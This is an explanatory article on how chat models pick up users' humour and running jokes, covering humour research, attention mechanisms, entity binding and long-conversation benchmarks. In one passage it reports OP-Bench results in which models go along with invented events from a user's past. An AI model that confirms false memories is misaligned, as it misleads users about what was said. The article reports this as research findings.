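# Why Chat Models Mirror a User's Humour and Running Jokes, and What This Shows About How They Track a Conversation

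## What a running joke is, and what a chat model sees when it replies

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers typed messages by predicting, piece by piece, what text should come next. Its replies often take on the user's humour. A dry user gets drier answers. The model also picks up nicknames that the user invented for a colleague or an appliance, and it sometimes repeats a joke from the start of a conversation many messages later, at an apt moment.

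When a friend picks up a running joke, it would suggest attention, memory and some fondness. A chat model could do the same by retrieving words from earlier in the conversation, imitating a style, carrying some internal representation of the tone, or following a general tendency towards playful and agreeable replies that its developers rewarded in training. These processes can operate at once and produce similar replies. Telling them apart requires some terms from the study of human humour and a rough understanding of how a model produces a reply.

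### Running jokes, callbacks and play frames

A running joke is a joke that people in a conversation keep returning to, usually changing it a little each time. A repeated remark counts only if it was a joke to begin with.

In comedy, a callback is a single later reference to an earlier joke. In an example from Nieman Storyboard's *Foreshadow forward; echo back*, a stand-up comedian complains that his parents once hired a 13-year-old to look after him, which he compares to going away for a week and hiring a horse to watch the dog. Much later in the show, he says of a high school party with no parents in the house, "We were like dogs without horses!" The second line gets the bigger laugh, although anyone who walked in late would hardly understand it, because nearly all of its meaning comes from the earlier joke.

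Fine and De Soucey (2005), in *Joking cultures*, argue that every group whose members keep interacting develops a joking culture, a set of humorous references that members know, can refer to and can use as a basis for further interaction. They draw on ethnographic studies of mushroom collectors and professional meteorologists. In both groups, they argue, joking smooths dealings between members, marks affiliation, separates the group from outsiders and brings members into line. A user and a model are at most a very small group. Shared references carry over easily to their conversation, because the earlier joke is in the text for either of them to refer to. It is less clear whether anything like affiliation carries over, or whether the two form what psychologists of language call a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two particular speakers to call something by a certain name.

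A joke also depends on both parties taking it as a joke. In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), the anthropologist Gregory Bateson describes watching two young monkeys play at a San Francisco zoo in January 1952. Their actions resembled combat, but even a human onlooker could see that they were not fighting and that the monkeys knew this too. Bateson reasoned that the monkeys must be exchanging signals that carry the message "this is play", so that a playful nip stands for a bite without meaning what a bite would mean.

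Bateson calls the resulting understanding a frame. A frame includes some messages, excludes others, and indicates how to interpret the ones it includes, much as a picture frame marks a painting as something to be viewed differently from the wallpaper. A play frame is the understanding that the speakers mean their words as play and not literally.

Frames break down easily. Bateson describes a peace-making ceremony in the Andaman Islands in which each side was free to strike the other. If someone mistook a ritual blow for a real one, the ceremony became a battle. Other people miss the frame altogether, like the radio listeners who sent aspirin to the station because a soap opera character had a cold. Most of the signals that set a frame are implicit, such as a laughing voice or a sudden change of pace or pitch in speech. A chat model that receives only typed text has to rely on wording, punctuation,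 any emoji and the earlier conversation.

### The Minister for Delays

The following conversation is invented. The numbers count only the user's messages, and the model answers each one.

In message 1 the user asks for help with a printer that keeps jamming and calls it "the Minister for Delays". The model explains how to clear the rollers and adds that the Minister may be waiting for the correct form. Both continue the joke for another couple of messages. In messages 4 to 11 they work on a cover letter, without jokes. In message 12 the user writes, "My train's cancelled. Guess who." In message 15 the user says that the delay made them miss a visit to their father in hospital.

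The Minister is an example of what the linguist Jennifer Hay calls fantasy humour, in which people make up funny imaginary scenarios or events, usually together, with each speaker adding something. Hay (2002), in *Male Cheerleaders and Wanton Women*, coded 815 instances of humour in conversations among young New Zealand friends. Fantasy made up 27% of them, second only to funny anecdotes at 35%. In one exchange, somebody wonders why so few people have discovered a restaurant with rave reviews, and a friend suggests that the cook had greased the reviewers up that day. A user who makes a printer a minister likewise leaves room for the model to add to the joke.

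In message 12, "Guess who" works as a joke only for a reader who connects the cancelled train with delays, and delays with the title "Minister", which was used before a long, serious discussion of a cover letter. The message does not contain "Minister", "printer" or "delay", so a reply that merely echoed it would miss the joke. The reader also has to extend the joke to the railways, because the Minister was originally a printer. Since the train really is cancelled, a good reply might congratulate the Minister on the new portfolio and then ask whether the user needs another route.

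The joke should stop at message 15, but the user doesn't say so explicitly, with a phrase like "seriously, though". Message 15 also contains the word "delay", so a system that brought the Minister back whenever the vocabulary matched would make the joke here, where it would hurt, after missing the user's invitation to make it at message 12.

### Humour support

Humour support is what a listener does to sustain a joke. Hay (2001) argues in *The pragmatics of humor support* that laughter is only one way to do this. Listeners also add more humour, play along with the gag, echo the speaker's words, talk over the speaker, offer sympathy, or contradict a self-deprecating joke. Hay says full support implies four things about the listener, which are applied to the invented chat in the last column of the table.

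| Level | What full support implies | A reply to message 12 that falls short here |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The listener has noticed the humorous frame | Asks the user to say who cancelled the train |
| Understanding | The listener has got the joke | Jokes that the user's boss must be behind it |
| Appreciation | The listener finds it funny | "The Minister again, I see", then straight to timetables |
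| Agreement | The listener accepts any message that comes with the joke | Laughs, then defends the railway staff |

Among the first three levels, appreciating a joke requires understanding it, and understanding it requires recognising it, but the reverse is not true. Listeners can therefore show that they got a joke without finding it funny. Agreement is somewhat separate. It matters most with teasing and self-deprecation, where a laugh can imply that the listener shares the low opinion expressed in the joke. A user who jokes about being too stupid to write a cover letter may want a reply that treats the joke as funny but rejects the claim.

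Bell (2015), in *Conceptualizing Failed Humor*, adds a fifth point at which humour can fail, since the listener may get through all four levels and still not join in. Bell also warns that the scheme is an idealisation, and that in real talk the points of failure have no strict order and can overlap.

Laughter is weak evidence of understanding, even between people. In a conversation that Bell reprints in a later chapter, *Triggers of Failure Specific to Humor*, a woman laughs briefly at a joke about a singing telegram and then admits that she didn't get it. In another, the author of a college guide laughs along while a television host jokes about wanting to avoid the party schools, but when his turn comes he can manage only more laughter and "I totally agree." Adding humour of one's own supports a joke more fully, but it is harder because it takes quick invention. A chat model can easily reply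 "Ha!", but a fitting remark about the Minister and the railways is difficult to produce without some use of the earlier joke.

Silence after a joke can also have more than one cause. Bell describes a 2011 press appearance at which President Obama joked that a nominee, a former champion of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would give all the answers at his confirmation hearings in the form of a question. The audience, probably mostly reporters, hardly laughed until Obama told them it was a joke. Bell suspects that they knew the show well enough but held back because the occasion was serious. Similarly, a model that leaves the Minister out of eight messages about a cover letter may be doing so because the joke would be out of place there, not because it has lost track of him.

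Hay's levels concern what a response conveys, so a chat model's reply can convey appreciation in Hay's sense whether or not anything in the model resembles amusement.

### How a chat reaches the model

Before each reply, software joins the conversation so far, which the user sees as separate messages, into a single text for the model. Markers in the text show where each turn begins and whether it came from the user or the model. Instructions from the developer, which the user usually does not see, often come first.

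The model handles this text as tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one (usually with some randomness), and that token joins the end of the text. Then the process repeats, until the model produces a marker that ends the turn. If *c* is the whole conversation so far and the reply consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of that reply is

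P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *c*) = P(*y*₁ | *c*) × P(*y*₂ | *c*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *c*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

When the model answers message 12, *c* includes message 1 and the model's own remark about the correct form. The formula treats the latest message like any other part of *c*. If recent text has more influence, that is a result of training.

A model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, do not change between messages by default, so the printer episode leaves no trace in them. The model can refer back to the episode because it receives the full text of the conversation again before each reply. (In practice, the software saves some intermediate results to avoid repeating work, but these are computed from the same text.) Some products also have a memory feature, which adds notes or past chats to the text of new conversations.

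A model's context window is the text it can read when it produces a reply. The window has a maximum size, and when a chat outgrows it, the software has to cut or summarise part of the chat, possibly the messages that mention the Minister. Fifteen messages and a cover letter fit easily into any current model's window.

The model may not use the joke even when it is in the context window. To use it, the model relies on attention, an operation that draws information from earlier tokens as the model processes each token. The model computes one list of numbers for the current token, which works roughly as a search request, and another for each earlier token, which works as a label. The better a label fits the request, the more that token contributes. Training shapes both lists, and a match does not require identical words, so "Cancelled" can in principle draw on "Delays" from eleven messages earlier.

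Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing. This includes comic novels, scripts and long forum threads in which jokes recur, and a model will predict them better if it keeps track of who used which name for what. In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant with a certain manner by training it on example conversations and on judgements of which replies are better. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) credits recent progress in coding and creative writing largely to human-written training text, scale and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that turns people's preferences between replies into a reward.

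Pretraining seems poorly suited to teaching humour. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) point out in *Who's Laughing Now?* that it pushes a model towards likely text, while a joke has to violate an expectation. A running joke probably reduces this conflict, because once the Minister is in the conversation, his return is fairly likely, and the model can produce a callback without writing anything very improbable. This is an inference from the training objective, and nobody seems to have tested it on running jokes. At best, it explains why the name comes back, but not how the model brings it back at the right moment with a new twist.

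### The state of the evidence

A brief search found no controlled experiments on running jokes in chats between people and models, so much of what one can say about the Minister is inferred from experiments on other things. Loakman and colleagues found little research on generating and explaining humour beyond puns. Fettach and colleagues had five models pick the funniest of ten cards in thousands of rounds of a party game, but each round was independent, so no joke could return. In *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), people held live conversations with a chatbot that recommended films, then filled in questionnaires, partly to establish whether humour is an independent dimension of a chatbot's perceived personality. That question concerns a general trait rather than what happens to a particular joke.

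*LikeBench* (2025), which tests how likable models are to individual users, has the nearest measure, a "humor fit" score from 1 to 5. In its example of a good answer, the user makes a sarcastic remark about Amazon giving its employees free coffee but no free food, and the model matches the sarcasm and builds on it. The lowest score is for faults such as making up in-jokes that the user never shared and joking when it is clearly inappropriate, which would include a quip about the Minister at message 15. But the example is only one remark and one reply, so it doesn't show whether a model can return to a joke after other messages.

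A direct study of running jokes could use WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT that records who wrote each message and in what order. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), an analysis of morality and politeness in dialogue, uses a WildChat sample of 15,881 conversations and 473,962 messages. That is about 30 messages per conversation, which is long enough for a joke to appear, lapse and return. Researchers would still have to find the jokes and work out how often the same words would have come up anyway.

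## How a model finds and reuses an earlier joke

When the user writes "Guess who" in message 12, the text needed to understand it is eleven messages back. The closest evidence on how a model connects the two comes from experiments with simpler material, such as lists of names, trivia questions and repeated sentences.

To reply well, the model has to copy or adapt the name, retrieve what it stands for, and use it at the right moment. The experiments cover copying best, cover retrieval for simple facts, and barely address timing.

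### From message 12 back to message 1

The model turns each token of message 12 into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to the list, and another operation then processes each token's list separately. The numbers at "cancelled" come to reflect that a train is cancelled, and those at "who" come to reflect that the user wants the model to name somebody.

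By the end of the message, the model's internal activity may represent something like "a delay, and an obvious culprit". The words "the Minister for Delays" in message 1 match this well because they concern delays and name someone. Attention then brings forward information from those words about the title, the printer it belonged to, and perhaps the model's own remark about the correct form. This raises the probability that the reply will mention the Minister. Once the model has written "Minister", that word is also part of the text, which makes the rest of the name easy to find.

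Attention only carries information forward, from earlier words to later ones. If the user mentions the printer first and the nickname afterwards, the numbers at "Delays" can include information about the printer, but the numbers at "printer" can't include the nickname. The order in which a user introduces things therefore affects where the model can find them later.

For the current token, the model computes a query *q*, which is the search request described earlier. For each earlier token *j* it computes a key *k*ⱼ, the label, and a value *v*ⱼ, the information that the token passes on. If *d* is the length of the query and key lists, the score of token *j* is

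*s*ⱼ = (*q* · *k*ⱼ) / √*d*,

and its share of the attention is

*a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ).

The result is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its share. The shares add up to 1, so a larger share for one token leaves less for the others. If one token of the joke scores 4 and 200 other tokens score 1 each, the joke token's share is exp(4) / (exp(4) + 200 × exp(1)). That is 54.6 / (54.6 + 200 × 2.72), or about 9%.

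| Score of the joke token | Other tokens, each scoring 1 | Joke token's share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | about 9% |
| 4 | 2,000 | about 1% |
| 9 | 2,000 | about 60% |

With ten times as much other text, the joke token's share falls to about 1%, even though its match is unchanged. A joke can therefore lose influence in a long chat while it is still in the context window. But because the formula is exponential, a better match can more than make up for the extra text. A score five points higher multiplies the joke token's weight by about 148.

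A real model does many of these calculations in parallel. Each attention head does one, with its own way of computing queries, keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in all. One head might attend mostly to the Minister while others attend to the train, and later layers work with the combined result. A token can receive a large share of a head's attention and still have little effect on the result. Heads often attend heavily to an unimportant token at the start of the text, so *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each share by the size of the value before comparing heads.

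Researchers usually find out what an attention head contributes by replacing its output with zeros or an average and seeing what changes.

### Copying the name

The best-known copying mechanism is the induction head, which continues patterns from earlier in the text. If token A was followed by token B earlier, and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how this depends on two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer adds information to each token about the token before it. The induction head uses that information to attend to the token that came after A, and raises its probability. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens, so that phrases memorised in training can't explain the result.

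They followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early on, and the model's ability to use earlier text improved sharply at the same time. When they removed the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, nearly all of that ability disappeared. They did not run this test on their largest models, where the evidence is mainly that the two changes happen together. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment on somewhat larger models, which had to predict artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

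An induction head could finish the Minister's name, since "the Minister for" was followed by "Delays" last time. It could not easily start the callback, because "Guess who" has no words in common with the name. It might also interfere with a new twist on the joke. Olsson and colleagues tested their models on the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Once induction heads had formed, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" there, because they predicted "Dursley" again. A model that promotes the Minister to "Minister for Railways" has to overcome the same tendency to predict "Delays".

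Contextual entrainment is a cruder effect that doesn't need a repeated beginning. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that any token already in the text becomes more likely to appear again, even if it is irrelevant. They gave models a question, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, preceded by a related fact about bananas, an unrelated fact about the capital of Canada, or a single random word such as "Promotion". They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights. Words from the added text typically had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 without it, and could become 10 to 100 times more likely with it.

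The effect was stronger when the added statement was false, for example that bananas are green inside. Calling a printer a minister is also literally false, so the effect might be stronger for nicknames than for ordinary descriptions, but the experiment did not test nicknames.

Niu and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for the heads responsible and found 36 of the 1,024 for questions about capital cities. In one example, the model read that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then had to name the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" were its second and fourth most likely answers. With the 36 heads off, they fell to 53rd and 68th. Across all the capital-city questions, the distracting word had an average rank of about 1,757 without the added text, 38 with it, and 1,290 with the added text and the heads off. Turning off the heads lowered accuracy on arithmetic, spelling correction and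 translation by at most 3 percentage points.

Other kinds of question involved different sets of 30 to 110 heads, so the heads that retrieve a capital city may not be the ones that retrieve a nickname. The distracting text also came directly before the question, not eleven messages earlier.

Entrainment could make "Minister" more likely to appear in the reply to message 12, where an induction head has nothing to continue. But a word that starts with a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming next and becomes a hundred times more likely still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance, so some other process has to connect the cancelled train with the Minister.

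### Retrieving what the name stands for

Feucht and colleagues found that four open models, each with about 7 to 8 billion weights, can copy a meaning separately from the words that express it. Some attention heads, which they call token induction heads, copy the next token. Others, called concept induction heads, copy a whole word at once. To find the concept induction heads, they looked for heads that raised the probability of a word's second piece before the model had written the first. If a head makes "ax" more likely before "w" has appeared, it is probably copying the whole word "waxwing".

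They then switched off each kind in turn and gave the models lists of words to copy, translate, or replace with synonyms or antonyms. Without the concept heads, the models got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy. Without the token heads, they could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, one of the four models. With 32 token heads off, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy exactly, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a short program in a different but equivalent form.

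A model using only the concept route might answer message 12 with "your friend at the ministry" instead of the exact title. But "cancelled" and "Delays" are not synonyms or translations. Connecting them takes some knowledge of trains, and the word lists did not test that kind of link.

The model also has to track what the name refers to. If the user had called the printer the Minister for Delays and their boss the Duchess, the model would need to match each nickname to the right one. Researchers call this entity binding, the linking of a name to its attributes.

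Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, told models, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model gives each pair a tag. The tag is an activation vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that researchers can measure or add. If *E*ₖ is the name in pair *k* and *A*ₖ its attribute, then

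representation of the name = *f*(*E*ₖ) + *b*(*k*)

representation of the attribute = *g*(*A*ₖ) + *b*′(*k*),

where *f* and *g* represent the content, and *b* and *b*′ the tag for that pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the attribute whose tag matches Bob's.

Researchers tested this by swapping tags inside LLaMA-30b, a model with about 30 billion weights. The model normally answered at least 99% of the questions correctly. After they swapped the tags on the two countries, accuracy fell to 3% or less, because the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the tags on the names had almost the same effect. When they swapped both, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Adding random vectors barely lowered accuracy. This is strong evidence that the tags cause the answers, at least for two people and two countries.

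Longer lists are more complicated. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights, using lists of up to 20 facts such as "Ann loves pie". The models combined three ways of finding an answer:

- **Position:** the model looks for, say, the fourth fact in the list.
- **Wording:** it looks for the fact that contains the name or thing in the question.
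- **A direct pointer:** an earlier step has already located the answer word, and the model follows a pointer to it.

Retrieval by position worked well at the start and end of the list but explained only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. A formula that combined all three retrieval methods predicted one small model's answers with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every answer as equally likely. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put thousands of tokens of filler between the facts, retrieval by wording weakened, and retrieval by position became less precise except for the first fact. A model might therefore retrieve a nickname more easily if it came from the first message of a chat, although a chat is much less orderly than these lists.

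The Minister also has several attributes, including being a printer and waiting for the correct form. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied passages of several sentences in which each person or object had several properties. They found something like a grid in the activity of Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, with the person or object along one side and the type of property along the other. Disturbing this part of the activity sharply reduced accuracy, while similar disturbances elsewhere had little or no effect.

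In message 12 the joke changes, because the Minister now seems to run the railways as well. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested how models handle changes to facts. They told models which object was in which box, then that two boxes had swapped contents, and then asked what was in one of them. The models seemed to keep the original pairs and apply the swap when the question came, rather than rewrite the whole arrangement when they read about the swap. In a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, 38 of the 672 heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads of the same size. A chat model might also keep the Minister as a printer and add the railways only when a reply requires it. The swap was stated outright, though, whereas the chat model has to infer the Minister's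 new responsibilities.

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, ran tests that more closely resemble a chat. In some of their tests on Qwen3-32B, the user and the model took turns describing fictional characters. The researchers could read a character's traits from the model's activity during later turns, and this worked for longer with a character the user had described than with the ones the model had described just before and after it. This suggests that models may also keep track of nicknames users invent, but the difference was small and was found in only one model.

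One nickname is also not much to keep track of. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many name-and-task pairs open models with up to 12 billion weights could handle before recall fell halfway to chance. The median was 3 pairs for models built with pre-2023 training methods and 16 for newer ones. Today's leading chat models are probably much better at this. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" and asked who does what. Qwen3-32B did little better than chance, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually answered correctly.

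### A model's own jokes as examples

A chat model reads its own earlier replies as part of the conversation, so each joke it makes is also an example of how it answers this user. If its replies to messages 1, 2 and 3 all end with a remark about the Minister, ending the fourth reply with another fits the pattern.

Repetition is known to feed on itself in this way. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) measured how likely a model was to produce a sentence *s* after reading it *N* times. If *s* has *L* tokens *w*₁ to *w*_L, the measure is their average probability:

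TP(*N*) = (1/*L*) × Σᵢ P(*w*ᵢ | *N* copies of *s*, then *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁).

After ten repetitions, every model tested gave the sentence a much higher probability. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found the same trend in text a model had written itself, where the probability of a repeated word rose almost steadily with each repetition. According to *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), this rise can trap a model in a loop, and one suggested cause is the large amount of repetitive text in training data.

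Running jokes usually change a little each time, but these experiments used exact repetition, so they explain catchphrases better than callbacks. A model that ends every reply with "the Minister sends his regards" may simply be in a mild version of the repetition loop.

Models can continue looser patterns too. Olsson and colleagues describe one attention head in a model with 13 billion weights. They tested it on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. About 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the same type, even when the words were different. A similar head could in principle help a model continue a pattern like "answer the question, then add a line about the Minister". But they present this head as an anecdotal example, and it matched simple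 categories, not jokes.

By message 12, the model has given three joking replies, then eight serious ones about a cover letter. If it only imitated its recent replies, it would probably give another serious one. To return to the joke, it has to give "Guess who" more weight than those eight replies.

### Preparing a punchline

Many jokes depend on their last few words, and the earlier words have to lead up to them. Writing such a joke looks difficult for a program that writes one token at a time.

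Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, sometimes prepares for a word well before writing it. They asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Activation vectors for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" vector, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also added the vector for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. In the couplet they examined most closely, this worked only at the line break.

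The chosen word also influenced the words before it. The activity for "rabbit" helped produce the word "like" earlier in the line, which set up a comparison that could end with "rabbit".

The poem result makes it plausible that a reply such as "I see the Minister has been given the railways" could work in a similar way, with "railways" already active when the model starts the sentence. However, a rhyme leaves few words to choose from and always comes at the end of the line. A joke has neither constraint, and nobody seems to have looked for planned punchlines. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their method missed some cases. They say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

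### Choosing the moment

Neither copying nor retrieval explains why a model would leave the Minister out of the cover letter but bring him back for the train. Contextual entrainment makes his name more likely in both places, because it does not depend on relevance. If the model stays serious at message 15, despite the word "delay", something else must outweigh that word's match with his name.

The heads may fail to pick out the joke. Queries depend on the whole message, so a message about a father in hospital may produce queries that match the Minister poorly. Alternatively, the heads may retrieve the Minister, and later layers may keep him out of the reply.

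Models can hold back a result in other settings. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the calculation (4 + 5) × 3, part of its activity pushed it towards answering 9. Other activity reflected the remaining multiplication, and the model used the 9 as an intermediate step to reach 27. Bogdan and Lindsey found that information can be present in a model without affecting its answer. They could read one character's traits from the model's activity on the words about the next character, but changing the traits there had virtually no effect when the model was asked whether anyone in the list was tall. Finding traces of the Minister in a model's activity at message 15 would therefore not show that he had influenced the reply.

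An experiment could test the two explanations by giving an open model the same chat twice, cut off once at message 12 and once at message 15, and measuring how strongly its attention heads draw on the Minister joke each time. If they draw on it only at message 12, the joke's timing depends on what attention retrieves. If they draw on it equally at both points, but the joke appears only in the reply to message 12, the model retrieves the joke at message 15 too but leaves it out of the reply.

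## What happens to a running joke in long chats and across chats

So far, the model has received the Minister joke through the text of the conversation. If the user keeps the chat going for months or opens a new one, the model may receive the joke some other way or not at all.

### Four places a joke can come from

A recurring joke can come from the conversation text, a summary that replaced older messages, a stored memory, or the model's weights, and the replies may look the same. If a user mentions a cancelled train and the model replies "The Minister strikes again", its input may have included message 1, or only a note about the user's nickname for the printer. The model could also have produced the reply without either, because giving grand titles to annoying objects is a common kind of joke.

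| Source | Test | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | Run the same chat again without any message that mentions the Minister | The joke disappears |
| Summary | After the software has summarised the chat, ask for the exact words of the first joke | The model gives the name but not the wording |
| Stored memory | Write "My train's cancelled. Guess who" in a new chat with memory on, then in another with memory off | The joke appears only in the first |
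| Weights | Complain about a printer many times, with memory off, from an account that has never contained the joke | The joke appears anyway |

For the first test, deleting message 1 is not enough, because the next few messages and the model's own replies also mention the Minister. Similarly, deleting an old chat is a poor test of memory, because a saved memory can outlast the chat it came from, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Switching memory off works better. ChatGPT has an "unpersonalized" temporary chat for this, while a Claude user can pause memory and turn off the search of past chats.

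A joke that passes the fourth test comes from either the developer's hidden instructions or the model's training. Training was the source of the goblins that some OpenAI models kept mentioning to users who had not brought them up.

The easiest test is to ask the model where the joke came from, but the answer is weak evidence. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked models about invented events from a user's past and scored the answers from 0 (went along completely) to 100 (fully resisted). Without a memory system, GPT-4o-mini scored 68 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26. With a memory system, neither scored above 27. Anyone who asks where the Minister came from can therefore also ask about a joke that never happened, to see whether the model claims to recall that one too.

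### How well models use early messages

In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that language models of the time used information best when it was near the start or end of a long text, and worst when it was in the middle. The best current models have largely overcome this for plain retrieval.

A common test is MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution. As *TrajLong* (2026) describes it, the user in a long conversation makes similar requests over and over, and the model then has to find and reproduce one specified reply. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) adds that each conversation contains 2, 4 or 8 distracting replies that closely resemble the right one, and that the score measures how similar the model's answer is to the target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these results for the hardest version:

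| Length of conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

The software developer Simon Willison commented that OpenAI may have solved one of the lasting problems of long contexts. A model this good at MRCR could almost certainly quote message 1 if the user asked for the first joke about the printer. But the prompts in MRCR specify what to look for, while a user who writes "Guess who" doesn't indicate that there is anything to find.

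Experiments in which the user gives information bit by bit are closer to ordinary chat. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split up 600 tasks that models could normally do from a single message. In one, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives at most one more fact per message. A second model played the user. Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

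Scores fell by 39% on average when the facts arrived over several messages. Rewording was not the main cause, because models that received all the pieces at once, as a list, kept about 95% of their original performance. To see what had changed, Laban and colleagues took the scores from the ten attempts at a task and computed

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

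Aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could still do the tasks in a good run, but the gap between a good and a bad run of the same task averaged about 50 points. Whether a model brings back the Minister in a single chat is therefore weak evidence about that model. It would be better to generate the reply to message 12 ten times and count how many replies bring back the Minister.

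Laban and colleagues also found that the models relied too heavily on the first and last messages. That would favour the Minister, who appears in message 1, over a nickname the user invents in message 7. Repetition also helped. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59 when the user gave the facts one at a time and 77 when the user also restated them all at the end. A user gives the model this kind of help each time they repeat a joke, but not while the joke lapses for eight messages.

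The cause of the drop is disputed. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models misread what the user wants rather than lack the ability to respond well, and they report that a method that targets this mismatch recovers much of the loss. If they are right, a model could still have the Minister joke in its context and take "Guess who" for a real question about the railway.

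Newer models still have this problem to some extent. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compared conversations in which users clarify, reject or revise a request with matched single messages. It found that frontier models do worse in the conversations, and that the gap sometimes grows as the conversation goes on. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeated the split-question design with systems that look up documents. Most lost accuracy, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance, so the loss is not inevitable.

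*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing callbacks, with 209 Chinese test conversations of 12 to 76 turns. In one, the user mentions that the couch is covered in cat hair. After dozens of turns about skincare, television and yoga, the user asks for ten easy flowers for the home. A good answer leaves out lilies, which are poisonous to cats, although the cat hasn't come up since. Other conversations end with a vague question such as "Does it still go that way?", where "it" refers to something much earlier but a more recent topic also seems to fit. "Guess who" is hard for both reasons. The model has to connect it to an old remark without being reminded, and after eight messages about a cover letter, the most recent candidate for "who" may be the employer.

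Ye and colleagues tested 22 model configurations. The score for each kind of task is the weighted share of requirements met, and an answer that gets the main point wrong scores zero.

| Task | Best score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Use a casual early detail | 71.2% (GPT-5.5) | 19.2% |
| Resolve a distant reference | 78.0% (Grok 4.5) | 20.8% |

Across all the tasks, GPT-5.5 met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. These figures are low partly because Ye and colleagues chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates for being hard and for separating the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have also released stronger models since. The kinds of failure are more informative than the totals. In one task about pets, Grok 4.5 retrieved the detail about the cat and applied it to lilies, but recommended other flowers that are poisonous to cats. Models also retained casual details better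 when the conversation included the assistant's earlier replies, which suggests that the model's own remark about the correct form could help it recall the Minister.

Real callbacks can reach much further back than 76 turns. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion over up to 120 days. Only 3.4% of the people's messages depended on something said earlier, but in those cases the earlier message was a median of 2,157 messages back. At 100 tokens a message, that is about 216,000 tokens, which would fit in a context window of a million tokens but not in one of 200,000.

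### When a chat outgrows the window

Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of 1 million tokens for its newest models in ordinary chats, and 500,000 or 200,000 for older ones. It puts 200,000 tokens at about 500 pages, so chats will rarely reach the limit without long attachments.

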